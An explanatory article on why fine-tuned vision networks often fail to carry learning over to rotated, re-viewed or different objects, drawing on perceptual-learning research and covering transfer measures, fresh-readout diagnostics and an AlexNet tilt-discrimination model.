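# How fine-tuned vision models fail to generalise across orientation, viewpoint and exemplar

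## Fine-tuning, narrow image sets and three kinds of change

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from a large and varied collection of images. Engineers use it to fit a general vision model to one job, such as reading dental images or identifying typefaces, when they have only a modest number of labelled pictures. Those pictures are often alike, showing a few objects upright and from one side. Training a network on them usually makes it better at judging new pictures of the same sort. The network often improves less, and sometimes not at all, on pictures where the object is tilted, seen from a different side or replaced by another of its kind.

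Learning shows partial specificity when only some of the improvement carries over. The vocabulary comes from psychology, where researchers had long known of the same pattern in people.

### Pre-training and the choice of weights

A vision network receives an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer uses adjustable values, called weights, to compute new numbers from those of the layer below. The upper layers' outputs are the network's features, a compressed description of the image. A final stage, the readout (many papers call it the head), turns the features into a decision. Training means running images through the network, measuring how wrong its answers are and adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

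Pre-training is the first, broad round of training. CLIP, an OpenAI network that appears throughout this research, was pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023, *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*). Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, and whoever does it must decide which of them may change.

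Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the network as $f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$. Here $x$ is the image, $g_B$ is the stack of layers that produces the features, $B$ stands for the weights in that stack, and $v$ holds the weights of the readout. Readout-only training, which they call linear probing, keeps $B$ at its pre-trained value and adjusts $v$ alone. Full fine-tuning adjusts both. (Kumar and colleagues keep the word "fine-tuning" for the full version. Here it covers any further training of a pre-trained network, readout-only training included.)

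There is a range of options in between. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) treats the choice as which layers to train: all of them, the last one, the last few or, less conventionally, some early ones while the later layers stay fixed. In its experiments, the best subset depended on how the new images differed from the old ones. Another option is to leave all the original weights unchanged and train small added components. The most common form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which *DinoDental* (2026), a benchmark for dental images, lists as one of three widely used strategies, alongside a fully frozen network and full fine-tuning.

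The choice of which weights to train matters because pre-trained features can be too coarse for the task. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) reports an extreme case from training DINOv2, a pre-trained network, to identify 394 typefaces. Training only the readout, about 606,000 weights, gave 36.6% accuracy, while training all 87.2 million weights gave 93.4%.

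But changing more weights can also raise accuracy on familiar images while lowering it on unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues compared readout-only training with full fine-tuning on ten pairs of image sets, in which the test images came either from the same source as the training images or from a different one. Readout-only training averaged 83% on the familiar images and 66% on the unfamiliar ones, while full fine-tuning averaged 85% and 59%. Most of the unfamiliar sets changed the style, source or subtype of the images, so these figures do not measure what happens when an object tilts or turns.

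### One kettle, changed in three ways

An invented example helps distinguish the kinds of change. Suppose a repair shop wants a network to tell apart two similar kettle models with the same steel body. Model A has a narrow spout and a rounded handle, while model B has a slightly wider spout and a squarer handle. The shop has one kettle of each model. It stands them on a bench and takes a few hundred upright photographs with the spout facing the camera, so the body hides the handle. It then fine-tunes a pre-trained network on these photographs, and the network classifies 95% of new front-view photographs of the same two kettles correctly.

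A narrow training set is one that varies little in some respect. This one is narrow in three respects, since it contains a single orientation, a single viewpoint and a single exemplar of each model.

Orientation is the rotation of a pattern or object within the image plane. If the photographer rolls the camera a quarter turn, kettle A appears to lie on its side with its spout still facing the viewer. The same parts remain visible, and the distances between them stay the same. Only their positions in the picture change, so turning the picture back restores the original. Lawson, Humphreys and Jolicoeur (2000), in *The Combined Effects of Plane Disorientation and Foreshortening on Picture Naming*, likewise describe rotation in the plane as a rotation about one axis that leaves the visible surfaces unchanged.

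Viewpoint is the direction from which a camera or an observer sees a three-dimensional object. To change it, the photographer keeps the camera level and turns kettle A a quarter turn on the bench. The spout now appears in profile, so its width, the only cue in the training photographs, is no longer visible, and the handle has come into view. No operation on the first photograph could produce the second, because the second shows surfaces that were not visible in the first. Psychologists call this change rotation in depth. It may also turn the object's longest axis towards the camera, which foreshortens the object and distorts its outline.

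Many familiar objects have an agreed right way up, which gives orientation a natural zero point. Lawson and colleagues point out that viewpoint mostly lacks one, because although people may favour certain views of an object, the favoured view varies from object to object and is hard to identify. A change of viewpoint is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which views the network was trained on.

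Both rotations make recognition harder for people too. In the first experiment by Lawson and colleagues, 72 students named line drawings of familiar objects. They made errors on 16.7% of trials when the object was upright and only partly foreshortened. Turning that drawing upside down raised the error rate to 25.9%, and turning the object in depth until it was fully foreshortened raised it to 38.9%. The depth turn was only 20 degrees, so these figures do not show which rotation is harder per degree. *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation* reports that when objects on natural backgrounds varied strongly in size, position and both kinds of rotation, removing the depth rotation alone made people's accuracy about 20% higher.

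An exemplar is an individual member of a category. To change the exemplar, the shop borrows another kettle of model A and photographs it upright from the front. The photograph shows the same sides in the same positions, but this kettle has limescale around the spout and a dent in the lid. No rotation or other geometric rule turns the old picture into the new one. The two kettles share the features that define model A, but the training photographs didn't show which features those were. In every training photograph, a scratch on the shop's own kettle distinguished A from B as reliably as the width of the spout did.

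A kettle of a third model, C, would be a new category, not a new exemplar. Research on fine distinctions often tests generalisation to new categories too. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which a network trains on some classes within a domain, such as certain car models or mushroom species, and is tested on other classes from the same domain.

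### Transfer, specificity and invariance

Transfer is improvement, caused by training, on images or tasks outside the training set. Specificity is the failure of a learned improvement to transfer. Because both definitions concern improvement, a score taken after training is not enough to establish either. Suppose the kettle network began at chance, 50%, on both frontal and sideways pictures, and fine-tuning raised it to 95% on the frontal ones and 70% on the sideways ones. Its learning would show partial specificity, because it gained 45 points on the frontal pictures but only 20 on the sideways ones. If it had begun at 70% on the sideways pictures, the same final scores would show no transfer.

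Yashar and Denison (2017), in *Feature reliability determines specificity and transfer of perceptual learning in orientation search*, applied this definition to people using two comparisons. Performance on the new orientation had to be better than that of people who had not practised on it, but worse than that of people who had. They compared performance on the same orientation because one of the two was harder from the start, and worse performance on it could be mistaken for a failure of transfer. Learning transferred fully from the first orientation to the second, but only partly from the second to the first. Each group had only five people, but the result suggests that partial specificity may not be a fixed trait of a learner.

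Specificity first became a research topic in perceptual learning, the field that studies lasting improvement in a perceptual judgement through practice. Xiong, Zhang and Yu (2016), in *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity*, note that researchers had for decades regarded specificity as the distinguishing feature of this kind of learning. In their own baseline test, about a quarter of the gain from practice at one tilt transferred to the perpendicular tilt. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences*, cite a classification by the psychologists Dosher and Lu, who sort specificity by what the learning is tied to: the place on the retina, the trained eye, the feature or object, the kind of judgement, or the setting of the test. Chen and colleagues report that partial specificity and partial transfer are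 common in every class.

Invariance is a different property, though discussions of transfer often confuse the two. A response $f$ to an image $x$ is invariant to a set of transformations, such as rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, if it stays the same when any of them is applied to the image: $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ for every $t$ in the set. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts this with equivariance, in which the response changes in a regular way that corresponds to the change in the image.

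Transfer compares responses before and after training, whereas invariance describes a response at one moment, and an invariant response can still be wrong. A network that answers "model A" to every picture is invariant to tilt, viewpoint and exemplar, but it is right only half the time. Lawson (1999), in *Achieving visual object constancy across plane rotation and depth rotation*, explains that a visual system that ignores most variation will easily recognise a dachshund and an Alsatian as dogs but struggle to tell the Alsatian from a wolf. The kettle network faces the same conflict, because it has to ignore the kettle's rotation and still register a small difference in the spout.

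An invariant response can also arise in two ways. *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision* distinguishes intrinsic invariance from example-based invariance. Intrinsic invariance belongs to the underlying representation, so it extends to an object the first time it is seen. Example-based invariance comes from having seen the same object in many views, and any system with enough memory and data can have it. It would not help with the shop's kettles, because the network has been shown them from one side only.

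### Three failures with the same score

Suppose the fine-tuned network scores 60% on side-on photographs of the two kettles. There are three explanations for this score. The new skill may not have transferred to side-on views, the pre-trained network could already have been poor at side-on kettles, or fine-tuning may have damaged features that used to distinguish the handles quite well.

Training new readouts can distinguish these cases. The engineer freezes the pre-trained network, trains a new readout on labelled side-on photographs and tests it on others, then repeats this with the fine-tuned network. Each new readout measures whether the features still contain the difference between the kettle models, regardless of how the network's own readout uses those features. The percentages below, like the kettles, are invented.

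| What went wrong | Fresh readout, pre-trained features | Fresh readout, fine-tuned features | Fine-tuned network as it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features poor from the start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| New skill did not transfer | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Fine-tuning did damage | 90% | 60% | 60% |

Real cases can mix all three. There is good evidence that the first occurs without any fine-tuning. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for views at which a slight shift of the camera changes a network's features a great deal. They divided these unstable views into uncommon ones and "accidental" ones, which hide the structure of the object, as when a painting is seen edge-on. In a collection of real videos, CLIP, with no further training, named the object correctly in 78.6% of stable views, 68.5% of uncommon views and 48.4% of accidental views. Blur and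 obstructions also made some of those video frames unstable, so viewpoint does not explain the whole drop. But the drop was steeper in a cleaner collection of rendered household objects, where the right name was among CLIP's first five guesses for 68.7% of stable views and 3.0% of accidental ones. Some of these pictures lack the information needed to identify the object, and no network could recognise the kettles in a photograph taken from an angle that hides both spout and handle.

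The second failure leaves the features intact. Perhaps the network's readout has come to rely on the width of a dark patch near the top of the picture, which was the mouth of the spout. That patch is missing from a side-on photograph. The network still has features that respond to handles, but training never required the readout to use them.

Mukhoti and colleagues measure the third kind of change. They train a new readout for a task outside the fine-tuning set, once on the fine-tuned features and once on the pre-trained features, and subtract the pre-trained accuracy from the fine-tuned accuracy. They call a negative difference concept forgetting. They fine-tuned CLIP by six methods on ten tasks. After training on satellite images, for example, the difference was negative on every other set of images under every method, except for a set of textures under one method. Huang, Seto and colleagues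 (2025), in *Proxy-FDA*, report that concept forgetting is still common in fine-tuning large pre-trained vision models, and offer a method that reduces it.

Mukhoti and colleagues use a fresh readout because an old one can give misleading results. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its features with encoded class names. If fine-tuning shifts the image features but not the encoded names, the two no longer match and accuracy falls, even though the features may still separate the classes well enough for a new readout to restore it. Their experiments test other tasks rather than new views of the trained objects, so they show that fine-tuning can damage the features, but not how much of the failure on a turned kettle this damage would explain.

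Published scores often don't show which of the three explanations is right. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested five vision networks that had been broadly pre-trained and then fine-tuned on the everyday categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The task was to choose between two names for an object. On upright objects, four of the networks made no errors and the fifth made one in 51. On the same objects in odd poses, which mixed changes of orientation and viewpoint, the best of the five scored 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. People with unlimited time scored 98.9%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that handles both text and images, scored 97.7%. The researchers had deliberately included poses that fooled a sixth network, which may have tilted the test against networks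 in general, but on the remaining poses the best of the five still scored only 82%. The drop is large and real, but tracing it to weak pre-training, missing transfer or damage would require testing the networks on the same pictures before and after the ImageNet stage, with a fresh readout each time.

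## Measuring how far learning transfers

An engineer needs at least four measurements to find the cause of a low score. The engineer scores the network on the kind of image used for fine-tuning and on the changed kind, both before and after fine-tuning. In the kettle shop, the two kinds are front-view and side-on photographs.

Both sets of test photographs have to be new to the network. If the engineer reused the training photographs to score the front view, the network could have memorised some of them, which would make the improvement look too large and the share that transferred too small. Near-copies of training photographs cause the same problem. Wenliang and Seitz (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Modeling Visual Perceptual Learning*, made face pictures by blending a man's face with a woman's, so one face could appear in dozens of blends. They divided the original faces, not the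 blends, between training and testing: 49 men and 49 women supplied 2,401 training pairs, and 25 of each supplied 625 test pairs.

Before training, a network with a new readout scores at about chance on every kind of image, however good its features are, because the readout's weights start at zero or at random values. This makes the score a poor baseline. When Wenliang and Seitz fine-tuned a network pre-trained on objects, they used the score after the first training step as the starting level. They had set the readout weights to zero, so that step could change only the readout. Another option is to train a readout on the frontal photographs with the features frozen, and test it on both views. Comparing that network with a fully fine-tuned one shows what changing the features added.

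The order of the training images is usually random, so results also vary by chance and one run is weak evidence. A single unusual learner can distort even an average. In one control condition of the tilt experiment by Xiong and colleagues, the share of the gain that transferred averaged 0.24 across ten people, with a standard error of 0.24, because one person transferred everything. Ten runs of one network differ from ten people because they all start from the same pre-trained weights, so they only show how much fine-tuning varies. To find out whether the result holds more widely, the engineer has to repeat the experiment with other pre-trained networks.

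The last part of the basic design is an untrained control. People often improve at a test just by taking it twice, so researchers may compare trained people with a group that takes both tests without training, as in the experiment on noisy faces in *Feature discrimination learning transfers to noisy displays in complex stimuli*. In the baseline experiment by Xiong and colleagues, practice reduced the smallest tilt that people could detect by 42.1% at the trained orientation and by 11.8% at the perpendicular one. Eight other people, who never practised the task but were shown the perpendicular pattern without being aware of it, improved there by 9.7%. That change was not statistically significant, but it is nearly as large as the apparent transfer, so some of the 11.8% may have come from repeating the test.

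A network with fixed weights gives the same answers when tested again, so it needs another kind of control. One option is to fine-tune a second copy for equally long on two unrelated objects photographed on the same bench. If fresh readouts then separate the kettles equally well in both copies, training on kettles had no special effect on the features. *The Transfer of Object Learning after Training with Multiple Exemplars* reports that, after training, people did better on new exemplars of the trained objects than they had on the first day, but they did about as well on completely new objects. Without the control test on new objects, a general improvement at the task would have looked like knowledge of the trained objects.

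### Crossing the trained and tested conditions

Estimates of transfer depend on what the gain is compared with, because some kinds of image are harder to improve on than others. Suppose training a network on frontal photographs of kettles raises its accuracy by 30 points on frontal photographs and by 10 on side-on ones. The side-on gain is a third of the frontal gain. But if side-on kettles are so hard to tell apart that training directly on them would add only 15 points, the 10-point gain is two thirds of what was possible.

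In a crossed design, a researcher fine-tunes one copy of the network on condition A and another on condition B, for the same length of time, and tests both copies on both conditions. If $G_{A \to B}$ is the gain on B after training on A, the fair comparison is between $G_{A \to B}$ and $G_{B \to B}$, because both are gains on the same images. Pooling the two directions gives $(G_{A \to B} + G_{B \to A}) / (G_{A \to A} + G_{B \to B})$. Each condition contributes one gain to the numerator and one to the denominator, so the ratio doesn't depend on which condition the researcher chose to train on. The ratio can hide a difference between the directions, such as the one Yashar and Denison found, so the researcher should also report each direction separately.

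In *Perceptual Learning in the Absence of Task or Stimulus Specificity*, Webb, Roach and McGraw (2007) varied both the task and the orientation of the stimulus. They showed 24 people three blurred patches in a row, with the middle one where the person was looking. In the alignment task, people judged which side of the line between the outer patches the middle patch was on. In the bisection task, they judged which outer patch it was closer to. The row could be vertical or horizontal, which made four combinations of task and orientation. Each person trained on one combination for eight days and took a test on all four before and after.

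Learning did not transfer when only the task changed, or when only the direction of the row changed. It did transfer when both changed. The explanation lies in the judgement that each combination requires:

| | Vertical row | Horizontal row |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | left or right? | up or down? |
| Bisection | up or down? | left or right? |

Practising vertical alignment trained people to judge small shifts to the left or right, and horizontal bisection requires the same judgement. Changing only one factor at a time would have revealed two failures of transfer but not the improvement on horizontal bisection. Repeated testing can't easily explain that improvement, because the other two untrained combinations didn't improve.

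The result has limits. People improved only when the patches were more than 14 degrees of visual angle apart, and the transfer curve pools all four groups. The middle patch also stayed near the same place on the screen, so people could have learned where it belonged without comparing it with the others. Webb and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because people are much worse at judging absolute position than relative position.

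Networks could produce similarly surprising results. A network trained to recognise kettles might rely on where the edge of the spout appears in the picture. It could then fail when the kettle is tilted or moved alone, but succeed when both changes together return the edge to its original position.

In human experiments, crossing can replace the test before training. Jeter, Dosher and colleagues (2010), in *Specificity of perceptual learning increases with increased training*, randomly assigned people to start with one of two equivalent tilt tasks and later switched them to the other. The first scores on the starting task served as the baseline for the changed one. They avoided testing the changed task early partly because previous work suggested that such a test can itself cause transfer. Lange, Lowet and colleagues (2018), in *Within-quadrant position and orientation specificity after extensive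 orientation discrimination learning*, left out early tests at their new positions for the same reason. An engineer can test a network before training without causing transfer, because the test need not change its weights.

### Three ratios for the same four scores

Let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be accuracy on the kind of image used in training, before and after training. Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the corresponding accuracies on the changed kind, and let $g$ be the accuracy of guessing.

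The transfer index, $C_1 / T_1$, is accuracy on the changed images divided by accuracy on the trained kind. Wenliang and Seitz tracked it while training their network on simple tilted patterns. Its chance-corrected form, $(C_1 - g) / (T_1 - g)$, first subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing, $g$, from both. The transferred gain, $(C_1 - C_0) / (T_1 - T_0)$, is the improvement on the changed images as a share of the improvement on the trained kind.

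Suppose guessing gives 50% accuracy, the model starts at 60% on both the trained and the changed kinds of image, and training raises these to 90% and 70%. The transfer index is 70/90, or 0.78. The chance-corrected index is 20/40, or 0.50, and the transferred gain is 10/30, or 0.33. A reader who saw only one of these measures might conclude that most, half or a third of the learning transferred, depending on which one it was.

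The differences matter more when the starting level changes. In every row of the next table, accuracy on the trained kind rises from 60% to 90%.

| Changed images, before and after | Transfer index | Chance-corrected index | Transferred gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, then 70% | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 60%, then 70% | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 70%, then 70% | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 75%, then 70% | 0.78 | 0.50 | −0.17 |

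In the last row, the network does worse on the changed images after training than before, but the transfer index is still 0.78. Neither version of the index includes a score from before training, so neither can show this decline. Both measure how evenly the finished network performs, which is often what a user wants to know but isn't transfer as defined here.

The plain index also has a lowest realistic value that depends on the number of classes, which is its second defect. A network that scores 90% on the trained kind of image and at chance on the changed kind has an index of 0.56 with two classes and 0.11 with ten. Correcting for chance brings both to zero. If accuracy on both kinds of image starts exactly at chance, the chance-corrected index equals the transferred gain. This happens with an untrained readout, but the starting accuracy then reflects the lack of a trained readout rather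 than the quality of the features.

Psychology papers use different ratios to measure transfer, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. Xiong and colleagues use "transfer index" for what is called the transferred gain here, and so does *Occipital and parietal non-invasive brain stimulation enhances perceptual learning and transfer*. Jeter and colleagues use a specificity index, which is the fraction of the original improvement that is missing when the changed task begins. This index equals one minus the transferred gain if the two tasks would have started at the same level without training.

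Any ratio of gains becomes unstable when the gain on the trained images is small. *Effect of facial emotion recognition learning transfers across emotions* reports a ratio of 177.91% for one test condition, meaning that people improved more there than in the condition used for comparison. The paper gives no ratio for another experiment, because training had little effect. The order of averaging also changes the ratio. Xiong and colleagues found mean reductions of 11.8% and 42.1%, which give a ratio of 0.28. They report 0.25 because they calculated each person's ratio before averaging. Publishing the four scores for each run avoids this ambiguity.

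Lange and colleagues wanted to know whether people who learned more also showed more specificity. They point out that the usual specificity index divides by the amount learned, so correlating it with learning would have meant correlating a number with part of itself. They therefore measured learning and specificity with separate formulas based on different test results.

### Ceilings, floors and thresholds

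Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so a test can record only a small gain when accuracy starts high. Suppose the trained kind of image goes from 60% to 90%, as before, but the changed kind goes from 90% to 98%. Errors fall by three quarters on the trained kind (from 40% to 10%) and by four fifths on the changed kind (from 10% to 2%), but transfer looks poor because the transferred gain is only 8/30, or 0.27.

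One remedy is to convert accuracy to $d'$, a measure from signal detection theory. The theory treats each decision as a noisy reading on a scale, and $d'$ is the distance between the two classes on that scale. The conversion spreads out scores near the ceiling. For a network with no preference for either answer, it raises the ratio in this example from 0.27 to 0.75. But $d'$ has no finite value when accuracy is exactly 100%, and near the ceiling it depends on a handful of errors.

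A test can also hide learning by being too hard, which is called a floor effect. If the network guesses both before and after training, the measured gain is zero, even if easier pictures would have shown an improvement.

Measuring a threshold deals with both limits because the difficulty varies. A threshold is the smallest difference that the network or person can judge at a fixed level of accuracy, such as 75%. To measure one for the kettle network, the engineer could render pairs of kettles whose spouts differ in width by 10 millimetres, then 8, then 6 and so on, and find where accuracy drops to 75%. The engineer would do this for both views, before and after training, and compare the thresholds.

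Researchers commonly find a threshold in one of two ways. Webb and colleagues tested a fixed range of offsets and fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the proportion of "right" or "up" answers. The steepness of the curve gives the threshold, and its midpoint shows whether the person leaned towards one answer. Separating threshold from bias is also useful for networks, because a fine-tuned network that answers "model A" too often for side-on kettles will lose accuracy, even though it may still distinguish the models. The other method is a staircase, which adjusts the difficulty based on previous answers. Lange and colleagues divided the tilt difference by 1.2 after four correct answers in a row and multiplied it by 1.2 after each error, which settles at the difference where about 84% of answers are correct.

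*Perceptual learning of second order cues for layer decomposition* illustrates what thresholds add. Before training, people performed around chance when judging the apparent depth of briefly shown patterns. After training, they were 96% correct at the trained orientation when the depth cue was strongest, leaving little room for a higher score. Thresholds, which also draw on weaker cues, were still better at the trained orientation than at one turned by 45 degrees.

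The difficulty of the test can also decide whether transfer appears. Jeter, Dosher and colleagues (2009), in *Task precision at transfer determines specificity of perceptual learning*, concluded that specificity depends mainly on how fine a distinction the later test requires, rather than on how hard the training was. If that is right, the same trained network could seem to transfer its skill on a test with coarse differences and fail on one with fine differences. Measuring thresholds, however, requires images whose difficulty the engineer can adjust. Rendered kettles allow this, but ordinary photographs usually don't, and for those, accuracy at a few levels of difficulty may be the best available measure.

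### Testing many angles

Testing at a single angle doesn't show how accuracy falls as the picture is rotated further. Suppose two networks fine-tuned on upright kettles both score 60% when the picture is turned by 90 degrees. One may have kept its full accuracy up to 60 degrees and then dropped abruptly, while most of the other's drop came within the first 15. Only the first would be reliable with a slightly crooked camera.

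The usual test angle of 90 degrees is a poor choice if a study uses only one. It is the largest possible change of orientation, because a striped pattern looks the same after half a turn, apart from the position of the stripes. Wenliang and Seitz found more transfer in their network at 45 degrees than at 90, a difference they would have missed if they had tested only at 90.

Lange and colleagues trained people on a pattern 6 degrees from the centre of gaze, then tested them at 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 degrees to see how the skill spread in each direction. Ten untrained people had taken the test at all five distances, which let the researchers allow for differences in difficulty. If changes in early visual areas contributed to the learning, the researchers expected the skill to spread further outwards than inwards, because those areas devote more space to central vision. The scores tended in that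 direction, but a control experiment did not support this explanation.

A pre-trained network may already be most accurate on upright objects because most photographs show objects upright, so a peak at upright after fine-tuning doesn't prove that fine-tuning created it. Subtracting the accuracy before fine-tuning from the accuracy afterwards gives the gain at each angle. Repeating the test at several points during training also reveals generalisation lag, a delay between improvement on the trained images and improvement on the changed ones.

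### Relearning, and what each measure can detect

A network that fails on its first side-on kettle may still have learned something useful for side-on kettles, and training it further on them can reveal this. If a copy with the original pre-trained weights needs 400 side-on photographs to reach 90% accuracy, and the network already trained on frontal views needs 200, the earlier training has halved the number needed. Psychologists call this reduction savings, which can be written as $(n_0 - n_1)/n_0$, where $n_0$ is the number of examples needed without the earlier training and $n_1$ the number needed with it.

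Liu and Weinshall (2000), in *Mechanisms of generalization in perceptual learning*, trained people to distinguish the directions of moving dots and confirmed earlier findings that the skill did not transfer to a new direction. But according to an earlier conference version of the paper, people learned the new direction at twice the rate when they went on to practise it. This benefit would not show up if we measured only how much skill transferred before that practice.

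Jeter and colleagues (2010) went further and expressed transfer itself as an amount of practice. They described the threshold after $t$ blocks of training as $c(t) = k(t + t_e)^{-\rho} + a$, where $a$ is the level at which improvement stops, $k$ sets how far above it a learner starts, and $\rho$ is the rate of learning. The extra term $t_e$ is zero during the original training. On the changed task, it is the number of blocks that the earlier practice was worth. In four groups of seven people, who had trained for 2, 4, 8 or 12 blocks on patterns masked by visual noise, it came to 1.81, 1.44, 0.93 and 0.01. Two blocks of practice had transferred almost fully, and twelve had transferred almost nothing. (Without the noise, the longer-trained groups also had lower values, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.)

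The group with the longest training also learned the changed task more slowly than the original one. On patterns without noise, the fitted rate was 1.35 over the first eight blocks of the original task and 0.28 on the changed task. So earlier training can speed up or slow down later learning, and we can't predict which from the score at the switch.

Together with fresh readouts, these measures help separate the three explanations for a poor side-on score. If the network was already weak on side-on views, its score before training shows this, unless training started with a new readout. In that case, only a fresh readout can reveal the earlier weakness. The transfer index can't identify it, because a network that was always poor at side-on kettles can have the same index as one that became poor.

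When learning fails to transfer, the transferred gain is near zero. A ceiling or floor effect, or damage, can give the same result, so the engineer has to rule these out, using fresh readouts to check for damage. Savings in later side-on training then show whether the frontal training did nothing for side-on kettles or becomes useful after a few side-on examples.

A negative transferred gain, such as the fall from 75% to 70%, suggests damage but doesn't prove it, because the readout alone may be the cause. Negative savings also suggest damage, but an unhelpful readout left over from the first training can slow relearning too, so the engineer should start both networks with a new readout. The result of the fresh-readout test also depends on the number of labelled photographs. With thousands, a fresh readout may recover a distinction that fine-tuning has made faint, so the two networks will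 look equally good even though a test with 20 photographs might show a clear difference.

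## Orientation of simple patterns

Gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark stripes, are a simpler test of orientation than kettles because turning a grating changes only the direction of its stripes. Experimenters can also set the difficulty exactly by choosing how many degrees separate the two tilts that a person or network has to tell apart.

Fiorentini and Berardi (1980) trained people to distinguish two complex vertical gratings. Snell, Kattner and colleagues (2015) recount in *Orientation Transfer in Vernier and Stereoacuity Training* that practice took people from near chance to near-perfect scores but gave them no advantage once the stripes ran horizontally. It also didn't help when the experimenters halved or doubled the spatial frequency, the number of stripes in a given distance.

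Many researchers took such results as a clue to where learning happens in the brain. In V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, many cells respond to only a narrow range of tilts. If practice with vertical stripes changes only the cells that respond to them, it can't help with horizontal stripes. But the cells could also stay the same while a later stage learns which of them to rely on, and learning to rely on the "vertical" cells wouldn't help with horizontal stripes either. So we can't tell from specificity alone whether the features or the readout changed in people, just as we can't tell from a low score on side-on kettles which of them changed in a network.

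If the readout explanation is right, a skill should transfer whenever the same rule works at both orientations. Snell and colleagues tested this with two small white squares, either one above the other or side by side. The squares were slightly out of line and appeared at slightly different depths through 3D glasses. Seven people practised judging the misalignment, and nine practised judging which square was closer. Each person trained on one arrangement for 7,500 trials and took tests on both before and after training. The smallest offset people could judge in the trained arrangement fell by 39% in the alignment group and 44% in the depth group.

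When the arrangement turned by 90 degrees, the alignment group showed no significant transfer, while the depth group showed significant transfer and no sign of specificity. Turning the squares leaves the depth question unchanged but changes the alignment question from "left or right?" to "up or down?", the same change that blocked transfer in the experiment by Webb and colleagues. Both groups trained on the same kind of display, so the display can't explain the difference. However, the groups were small, and 12 of the 28 volunteers had left before training because they couldn't judge depth well enough. A null result from seven people can't rule out some transfer in the alignment task.

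### Precision and the visual hierarchy

How far learning transfers to other positions and tilts also seems to depend on how fine the judgement is. Ahissar and Hochstein explained this with reverse hierarchy theory, which holds that learning starts at the top of the visual system and moves to lower levels only when necessary. Cells at the higher levels respond across a wide range of positions and tilts. Their signals are good enough for coarse judgements, and learning at these levels transfers to other positions and tilts. Fine judgements need the sharper signals of lower levels, where cells respond to a narrow range, so learning there is more specific.

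The theory predicts that finer judgements will transfer less, that higher layers will change before lower ones, and that finer training will shift more of the change towards the lower layers. These predictions can be tested in a network.

Jeter and colleagues found that transfer depends more on the precision of the test than on the precision of the training. A skill learned on fine differences may therefore look narrow only because researchers usually test it on fine differences too.

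### A pre-trained network that compares tilts

Wenliang and Seitz built a network to study this question, and later researchers have adapted it. They started with AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012 already trained to recognise objects in photographs. They kept its first five layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and replaced the last three, which resemble the early visual areas less, with a readout that produces a single number.

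The network judges tilt by comparing two images, a reference and a target. It passes each through the same layers, which gives the numbers $h_r$ and $h_t$. The probability that it assigns to "the target is more clockwise" is

$$p = \frac{e^{h_t-h_r}}{e^{h_t-h_r}+1}.$$

A network given only one image would have to learn the reference tilt during training, and it would have no way to determine the new reference when the tilt of the stripes changed. Comparing two images lets the network attempt the same judgement at any tilt. It also gives the network a perfect memory of the first image, which people don't have.

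The images were Gabor patches, gratings that fade out smoothly towards the edges. Wenliang and Seitz fine-tuned the network separately for every combination of the following settings, which makes 2,880 conditions:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Reference tilt | 12 values, from 0° to 165° |
| Difference between reference and target | 0.5°, 1°, 2°, 5°, 10° |
| Width of one light-dark cycle, in pixels | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
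| Contrast | 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% |
| Noise level | 5, 10, 15 |

Each time, they started from the same pre-trained weights and trained every layer for 1,000 steps of 20 image pairs. They then tested the network on new patches like the trained ones, on patches turned by 45 or 90 degrees, and on patches with half or double the spatial frequency. Their accuracy score is the average probability the network assigned to the correct answer, so a network that answers correctly but with less confidence scores lower.

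The network learned coarse differences faster than fine ones, and its learning was partly specific to the training patches, especially to their orientation. When the test was as fine as the training, learning from finer training also transferred less to all four kinds of changed patch. Reverse hierarchy theory predicts this, but the result is ambiguous in the same way as the human experiments, because the networks with the finest training also took the hardest tests.

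To separate the effects of the training and test differences, Wenliang and Seitz tested every network at all five differences. The test difference explained at least 35% of the variation in accuracy on each kind of changed patch, with higher accuracy on coarser tests. The training difference explained much less (1.8% for patches turned by 90 degrees), and networks trained on finer differences tended to do better on the same test.

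The network therefore transferred more from fine to coarse judgements than from coarse to fine. This supports Jeter and colleagues' view that the test matters, but it also means that fine training did not in itself make the skill narrower. If the result holds for other networks, training on fine differences might help a skill carry over better to coarse judgements at a new tilt, though the benefit could still be tiny for a turn of 90 degrees.

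The transfer index fell at first during training and then rose slowly, although for the finest judgements on patches rotated by 90 degrees it was almost flat by the end. Accuracy took longer to level off on the changed patches than on the trained ones.

Wenliang and Seitz compare the early fall in the index with Jeter and colleagues' finding that people transferred less after longer practice. The resemblance is weak evidence, because a network that starts equally poor on both kinds of patch has an index of about one, which must fall if performance on the trained kind improves first. The later rise has no counterpart in those human results. It may partly be a ceiling effect, because the index rises whenever performance on the changed patches keeps improving after performance on the trained ones has neared its maximum.

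### Which layers change

Wenliang and Seitz measured the change in each layer by adding up the sizes of all its weight changes and dividing by the total size of its original weights:

$$d = \frac{\sum_i |\Delta w_i|}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

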